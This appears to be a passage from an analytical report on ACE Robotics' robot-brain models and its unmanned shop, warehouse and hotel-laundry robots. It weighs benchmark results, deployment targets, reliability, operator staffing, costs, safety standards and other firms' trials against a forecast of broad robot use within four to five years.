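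Most of ACE-Brain-0.6's lead over Astra on the public average comes from Where2Place. Without that test, ACE-Brain-0.6 would average 74.4 and Astra 74.1. The RobotGrounding result is less impressive because Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose open model that ACE hadn't trained, also beats Astra there, with 92.02. ACE chose the question types for that test and trained its own model to answer in the required format. ACE also limited answers on most tests to 128 tokens, which may have restricted a model that does well by reasoning at length.

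The kinds of mistake the models make are more useful than the totals. Astra often points to an object that isn't there, whereas ACE-Brain-0.6 more often misses an object that is present. Astra's mistake could lead a robot to deliver the wrong bottle when a shop has run out of a drink, while ACE's would lead it to report that a drink has run out when it is in stock. ACE-Brain-0.6 is also clearly worse at choosing where to put an object when the location must meet several conditions. ACE's researchers think this is because their training examples mark free space in a flat picture. A patch of table can look empty in the image but have too little room for a hand, or be the wrong height to support a bottle.

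Even if the 9-billion-parameter model only ties the frontier model on average, that would be valuable for robotics, because a model that small is much easier to run on a robot, without waiting for a distant data centre. But accurate pointing is only part of the job. If a chore required ten correct locations and the robot never checked them, at 93.4% accuracy it would get all ten right about half the time, and it would still have to make the movements correctly.

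BAAI's ranking of robot reasoning produced different results from ACE's comparison because it covers much more than pointing. It tested 30 models on more than 13,000 questions from 27 public benchmarks. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 75, and closed general-purpose models took the top three places. The best model built for robots, RynnBrain1.1, came 18th with 49.5, despite having 122 billion parameters. On average, the models scored 83.8 for scientific understanding but only 37.8 for short-term memory, which a robot needs to remember which cupboards it has already checked.

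ACE's research suggests that a small model can catch up by training on more varied data. Each doubling of the training data raised the public average by about 2.4 points when the new data included new kinds of question or scene, but by less than one point when it came from the same sources. The result is about pointing at pictures, but it is another reason to doubt that ACE's ten million hours will help much if most of them show the same factory jobs.

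A model that leads on one set of tests can rank low on another, as ACE Robotics' previous model shows. When the company launched Kairos 3.1 in July, it said that ACE-Brain-0.5 had achieved the best published results on 12 public evaluations. Three months later, *ACE-Brain-0.6* reported that ACE-Brain-0.5 averaged 63.66 on the seven grounding tests, below the general-purpose model that ACE used as the starting point for the newer model. On RobotGrounding, ACE-Brain-0.5 scored 66.91, second from last among the 14 models. The two results don't conflict, because the July claim covered other tests, including navigation and progress through a task.

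### Shared tests still to come

At the same July event, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, Shanghai's Artificial Intelligence Association and a regional branch of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched PHYSICAL IQ, with more than 20 universities and companies taking part. ACE, which organised the forum, describes PHYSICAL IQ as a unified benchmark for embodied physical intelligence but doesn't explain what a robot has to do to score well. The name suggests a single score for physical ability. The organisers would have to show that such a score predicts how real robots perform, because existing benchmarks agree so little.

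BAAI is setting up a competition called the REAL Olympics with 17 organisations that could use robots, in logistics, car retail, household services and manufacturing. These organisations are helping to design the tasks, and BAAI intends to measure whether a robot succeeds, how much it costs to teach and how safe it is. BAAI has also proposed judging safety by whether a robot's behaviour harms people, because a robot can stay within its permitted movements and still hurt somebody.

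## From a capable model to robots at work

Wang Xiaogang bases the extra four to five years on what happened with language models. He told 王迪 that a ChatGPT moment is only a starting point, because language models took three to four years from 2022 to become highly productive. He expects robots to need a similar period of steady improvement before they change how much work gets done.

That would mean robots take only about a year longer than chatbots did, which seems optimistic. People used ChatGPT on phones and computers they already owned. Somebody has to build each robot, pay for it, fit it into a particular building, keep it running and make sure it doesn't hurt anyone, and a better model does only some of that work. But companies can start on the rest before the breakthrough, and ACE already has.

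### What ACE's robots do

Wang told Reuters about three settings for the robots, which were unmanned shops, hotels and instant-delivery warehouses. An instant-delivery warehouse is a small store, usually closed to the public, where couriers collect orders for customers nearby. The robot works there much as it does in an unmanned shop. It receives an order, finds the items on the shelves, picks them up and packs them. ACE Robotics sells one product for both shops and warehouses, Xiaoman, which connects the robot to the store's records of goods, shelf positions and orders. The company says it can install the system within days.

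One of these stores is a PetroChina petrol-station shop in Shanghai. Customers order through the delivery app Meituan, and the robot collects the goods from shelves up to two metres high, in aisles 75 centimetres wide. In July ACE listed PetroChina's shops among the places where it had deployed Xiaoman. Two months later, 财经网's *大晓机器人携手中国石油上海销售公司* (2026) reported that the first of these shops had entered trial operation, so ACE's July claim seems to have been overstated.

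In hotels, the robots do guests' laundry. They collect the clothes, run the washing machine and dryer, then fold the clothes and return them. ACE plans to add ironing. It estimates that about 80% of the demand comes at night, when hotels struggle to find staff. ACE also sells software for robot dogs that patrol outdoors, a use Wang didn't include in his three settings.

Asharq Al-Awsat reports that ACE uses other makers' humanoids in these settings, but the petrol-station shop is an exception. 财经网 describes the robot there, a wheeled machine with arms that move up and down, as ACE's own. This seems to conflict with the report that ACE has ruled out building robot bodies, unless ACE designs the machine and another company manufactures it.

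### How far ACE is from 10,000 shops

Wang told Reuters in August 2026 that ACE planned to be in at least 1,000 stores within a year and 10,000 within two. ACE's announcements name customers but don't give the total number of sites already running. The best indication is the size of one customer, Sense MartGo, a chain of robot shops run by a SenseTime affiliate. It had just over 20 shops in late September, according to 日照新闻网's *商汤善惠推出零售物理操作系统SenseMart OS，打通机器人与零售经营* (2026), and at least one other company's robots also work in them.

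If ACE's robots were in all of those shops, the company would have reached about 2% of its first target. It would have to add about 90 stores a month to reach 1,000 by August 2027, then 750 a month to reach 10,000 a year later. For comparison, 量子位's *老牌便利店机器人售货折戟* (2026) counts just over 100 robot kiosks and similar sites across all companies in China.

ACE may not have to find every site itself. In September, Sense MartGo's owner and several vending-machine operators launched a plan for the operators to open and run 10,000 robot shops. ACE could supply many of the robots, but so could its competitors.

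Even 10,000 stores would be a small share of Chinese retail. 央广网's *机器人走进便利店连续作业* (2026) cites company records showing more than 56 million retail businesses in China, or about 5,600 for every store in ACE's target. Many of those businesses have no use for a shelf-stacking robot, but the comparison shows how ACE could meet its target in 2028 and broad use could still come only in 2031 or 2032, as Wang expects.

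### Reliability

Suppose a shop robot makes 1,000 picks a day. At a 99% success rate it fails ten times a day, and at 99.9% it fails once. Even at the higher rate, 10,000 shops with one robot each would have 10,000 failures a day.

The table shows how many remote operators it would take to fix those failures, assuming each fix takes five minutes and each operator spends seven hours per shift on this work.

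| Success rate per pick | Failures per shop per day | Failures per day in 10,000 shops | Operator shifts needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 100,000 | About 1,190 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 10,000 | About 119 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 1,000 | About 12 |

Keeping one clerk in each of those shops around the clock would take about 34,000 seven-hour shifts a day. On these assumptions, even a robot that fails ten times a day could save a lot of labour, so 99% could be good enough. The operators would need some spare capacity, because failures bunch together when the shop is busy.

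Fixing a failure takes more labour if somebody has to go to the shop. A remote operator can steer the gripper back to a bottle it missed, but can't easily sweep up broken glass. If one failure in ten needed a visit, 10,000 shops with a 99% success rate would need 10,000 visits a day. If each visit took an hour, including travel, the visits would require more staff than all the remote work. The cost of labour therefore depends most on how many failures need a person on site, and companies rarely publish that number.

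In March 2025 Hongqi, a large chain of convenience stores in Sichuan, announced that it was developing a robot to sell goods at night in place of a clerk. It gave up 16 months later. An industry source close to the company told 量子位 that cold glass bottles collected condensation in summer, and the robot kept dropping and breaking them. It also struggled with awkward packaging and narrow aisles. Hongqi's whole research budget for 2025 was about 2.9 million yuan (roughly $400,000), which people in the robotics industry told 量子位 was far too little. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded company could do, although its robots would also have to handle wet bottles.

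### How many people help the robots now

A robot kiosk that 量子位 visited in Beijing saved no labour, because one attendant was on duty with its one robot for all 12 hours it was open. The attendant restocked the shelves, charged the robot and reported faults, which engineers tried to fix remotely. If a bottle was crooked or missing, the robot stopped and waited.

Robots at some newer sites need less help. In 大河网's *“春晚机器人”入职便利店* (2026), a co-founder of Galbot says that its robots run pharmacies by themselves at night, with people doing a little work during the day. ACE's robot dogs patrol part of the Shanghai riverfront, and a promotional article, 中华网's *行业首个！大晓「晓途」开启机器狗开放场景7×24小时自主运营新模式* (2026), describes one person supervising several of them remotely but doesn't specify how many. Wang didn't give a ratio either when he argued in November that robots need operators who can monitor them and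 take over.

In the shop example, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time needs 50 minutes of remote help a day, so one operator could handle a day's failures from about eight robots in a shift. At 99.9%, the operator could handle 84 robots. If ACE published the number of robots per operator and visits per site, outsiders could tell whether its shops were really unmanned.

### Speed

The robot in the Beijing kiosk took a little over 20 seconds to fetch a drink. At 20 seconds a pick, a robot can make 180 picks an hour, which is fast enough for many small shops. Customers may lose patience at busy times, but a clerk at a nearby convenience store told 量子位 that the robot there had already cut its time from almost a minute to between 10 and 20 seconds.

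A slow robot can also make up for its low speed by working longer. If it works at 40% of a person's speed for 20 hours a day, it does as much as a person in eight. This suits hotel laundry, since most guests don't mind whether their shirts are ready at 3 a.m. or 5 a.m., but not an assembly line, where one slow worker holds up everyone else.

General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra are still far too slow to use directly, but robots can reuse their solutions. In ACE's hotel trial, Astra took more than 30 minutes to work out one new operation. ACE then saved the successful method as a skill, and the robot repeated the operation in under 19 seconds, 财经网's *大晓机器人双脑协同架构首次落地酒店洗衣场景* (2026) reports.

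### Hardware cost and maintenance

量子位 found one of the robots used in these kiosks on sale for almost 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), and an industry source put the cost of a complete kiosk at nearly a million yuan. According to press reports, one robot shop sold 21,000 yuan of goods in a week around the May Day holiday. If the shop kept 30% of that after paying for the goods, and every week matched the holiday week, it would take about three years to earn back a million yuan. Paying an attendant 25 yuan an hour for 12 hours a day would raise that to more than four and a half years.

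At that price, 10,000 kiosks would cost about 10 billion yuan, or $1.4 billion. ACE had raised a small fraction of that by August 2026, so its customers or their lenders would have to pay for most of the expansion. ACE can save money by putting robots into existing shops instead of building kiosks, but the robot is the most expensive part.

Many current buyers want robots to draw visitors rather than to do work. Jia Chuan, a former industry sales manager at the humanoid maker UBTech, told 量子位 that tourist sites and city landmarks account for 60% to 70% of robot kiosks. Visitors come to film the robot and are often pleased when it makes a mistake. These sales bring in money and experience, but the novelty won't last, and they don't show that an ordinary shop would save anything by buying a robot.

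A tester at the convenience store told 量子位 that a newly installed robot can't start work until somebody adjusts where and how hard it grips the goods. The store gave its robot only firm items, such as bottles and chewing gum, because a hand that could handle soft packets would have cost too much. A kiosk sells a few dozen products, while an ordinary convenience store sells 2,000 to 3,000 and keeps changing them.

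If two people needed a week to set up each shop, ACE would need about 375 installers to add 9,000 shops in its second year, which is manageable. But the robots would need repairs for as long as they were in use. If each robot needed a technician once a month, 10,000 robots would need more than 330 visits a day across many cities. ACE's Liu Chunxiao told 模速空间 that doing well in one shop isn't enough, because a hundred robots in a hundred shops have to be equally stable.

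### Safety approval

Engineers usually make an industrial robot safe by putting a fence around it and cutting the power if somebody gets too close. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power could make the heavy machine fall on that person. Engineers need other ways to make it safe, such as having it kneel or sit down in a controlled way before it switches off.

The International Organization for Standardization has been developing a standard for this problem, ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Its working group was still drafting the text in 2025. Such standards commonly take about three years, which would mean publication around 2028. This one is for industrial workplaces, so it wouldn't by itself settle what a balancing robot must do around customers in a shop or small children at home.

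ACE can avoid much of the problem by using wheels. A robot on a wide base stays upright when it stops, and a kiosk puts a counter between the robot and the public. The robot still has to avoid crushing fingers or knocking a bottle onto somebody's foot, but engineers have much more experience with those risks. The lack of a standard for balancing robots is therefore a bigger obstacle to humanoids in factories and homes than to ACE's shops.

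Governments can also keep robots out of their markets for reasons unrelated to workplace safety. Baptista and colleagues report that in July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission banned future imports of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots on national security grounds. If broad commercial use includes the United States, Chinese companies may have little part in it.

### What robots have done elsewhere

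China's 40,000 humanoid deliveries in the first half of 2026 are a poor measure of useful work because Unitree, for one, sells mainly to universities and research institutions. Baptista and colleagues describe humanoids as less efficient than people in most applications.

The few figures from factories support this. Michael Tam, an executive at UBTech, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the company's Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant, or about 72 an hour. That is real production work, but only one repeated task. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla wasn't yet using its Optimus robots in its factories in any material way.

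The best public trial in a shop took place on 2 and 3 November 2026, when six AgiBot robots worked for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store that stayed open to customers. *机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长* (孙 and 游, 2026) gives AgiBot's own count of 1,730 completed tasks, nearly 40% of which were greeting customers. The robots also fetched 369 items and checked the shelves 277 times. Excluding greetings, each robot completed about seven tasks an hour. The number of customers may have limited this rate more than the robots' speed, but one clerk could probably have handled the same load.

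The robots had to cope with customers who muddled the shelves on purpose and blocked the aisle. When one robot dropped a cake because it had used the wrong force, it adjusted its gripper and tried again. Early on, some orders also failed or didn't update, according to 东方财富网's *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026). These faults are unrelated to the robot's brain, but they still prevent customers from getting their coffee.

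In the same month, seven robots from the Shenzhen startup Ai² Robotics served drinks to journalists at the APEC summit's media centre for seven straight days. Xinhua's *Tech innovator advances embodied intelligence with productivity-oriented robots* (2026) describes them as reliable, but doesn't mention how many drinks they served or how often people helped them. A week of steady work is a good sign, but serving drinks at one well-staffed event is much easier than running a shop.

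The strongest results come from machines with much narrower jobs. The warehouse-robot company Geek+ tested an unmanned picking station at a Schneider Electric logistics centre in Shanghai. The station worked twice as fast as a person, with more than 99.99% accuracy, according to 量子位's *机器人干活，AI当厂长！* (2026), which appears to rely on the company's figures. If accuracy here means the share of picks completed, a station making 1,000 picks a day would fail at most about once every ten days. Companies considering a humanoid will compare it with machines like this as well as with a person.

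### Why broad use could come sooner

A robot can be useful without being general. One that can fetch 50 kinds of bottled drink from one type of shelf would fail Wang Xingxing's household test, but it could still work in thousands of similar kiosks. Shops have standard products and procedures, and many people in the industry expect robots to spread faster in commercial services than in factories, according to 21世纪经济报道's *商业场景加速突破* (2026). Liu told 模速空间 that he expects ACE's chosen settings to adopt robots quickly within the next year or two. If he is right, part of the four to five years will overlap with the wait for the ChatGPT moment.

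Prices should also fall. Unitree put a small humanoid on sale for 39,900 yuan in 2025, though it wasn't built for stacking shelves. Suppose a robot that can do that work costs 700,000 yuan now, and that each doubling of production cuts the price by 20%. The price would reach 200,000 yuan after between five and six doublings. That would happen around 2032, at the end of Wang's range, if production doubled every year, or in 2029 if production doubled every six months.

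A night clerk at an ordinary shop who earns 25 yuan an hour for eight hours every night costs 73,000 yuan a year. A robot that fully replaced the clerk would pay for itself in under three years at a price of 200,000 yuan, but would take almost ten at 700,000. These estimates exclude repairs and remote help.

The third reason is that robots at work produce data. If 10,000 shop robots each recorded ten hours a day, they would collect 100,000 hours daily, as much as Wang says the whole industry had accumulated over several years. These recordings would include the robots' own movements and failures, which recordings of people can't supply. But much of the data would be repetitive, and companies would have to decide what to do about the customers in the videos. ACE also won't have 10,000 shops before the end of 2027, so this data can't do much to bring about the breakthrough, though it could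 shorten the lag afterward.

ACE's hotel trial shows how learning on the job might work. The robot practised taking jeans out of a dryer 165 times in about 57 hours, while software proposed changes to the skill and tested around 80 versions. The average share of jeans left in the drum fell from 48% to 32%, and the best run left 19%. If every further 57 hours removed another third of the failures, the robot would leave 1% of the jeans behind after about 490 more hours, or three weeks of working day and night. Progress usually slows once a robot has fixed the common mistakes, so three weeks is probably too optimistic. But even a few months would be short compared with Wang's four to five years, and other hotels with the same dryer could use the improved skill.

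### Why it could take longer

The main difficulty is that workplaces differ, so a robot that works in one hotel may face a different dryer in the next. Ren Guanghui, a vice-president at AgiBot's research centre, told reporters that large-scale use depends on handling rare failures and adapting to a new shop from a few examples. It also depends on how many robots each maintenance worker can look after and on each robot's lifetime cost. He declined to give a date because he thinks it depends on the task. A ChatGPT moment would help most with adapting to new shops, and much less with worn motors, late spare parts and faults in the ordering system.

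Robots also compete with cheaper alternatives. When Hongqi abandoned its robot, it expanded a service in which staff watch over shops remotely at night, presumably while customers serve themselves. A vending machine can dispense a bottle without having to recognize it. The best reason to choose a robot over these alternatives is that it can also restock shelves, pack orders and make coffee, so a robot that does only one job well may not be worth buying.

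Having too many manufacturers could also slow adoption. In November 2025 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned that the country had more than 150 humanoid makers and that very similar products could flood the market, leaving less room for research. Competition lowers prices, and some failures among 150 companies would be normal. But a shop owner who buys a robot needs spare parts and software updates for years, and may wait until it is clearer which makers will survive.

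There is already some evidence of oversupply. The head of retail at a company that makes robot brains told 量子位 that many makers of robot bodies approach the company because they have nowhere to put their robots. If that is typical, factories could produce many more robots than businesses want, and shipments could keep growing much faster than the useful work robots do.

Homes will probably come last, and Wang agrees. He told 王迪 that homes are the largest potential market but also an uncontrolled environment where robots must be very safe and reliable. A shop can keep its aisles clear, choose firm packaging and pay somebody to watch the robot remotely. Most families won't rearrange their homes for a robot or let a stranger watch through its cameras. Four to five years is a believable estimate for shops, warehouses and hotel laundries, but it looks too short for "across sectors" if those sectors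 include the home.
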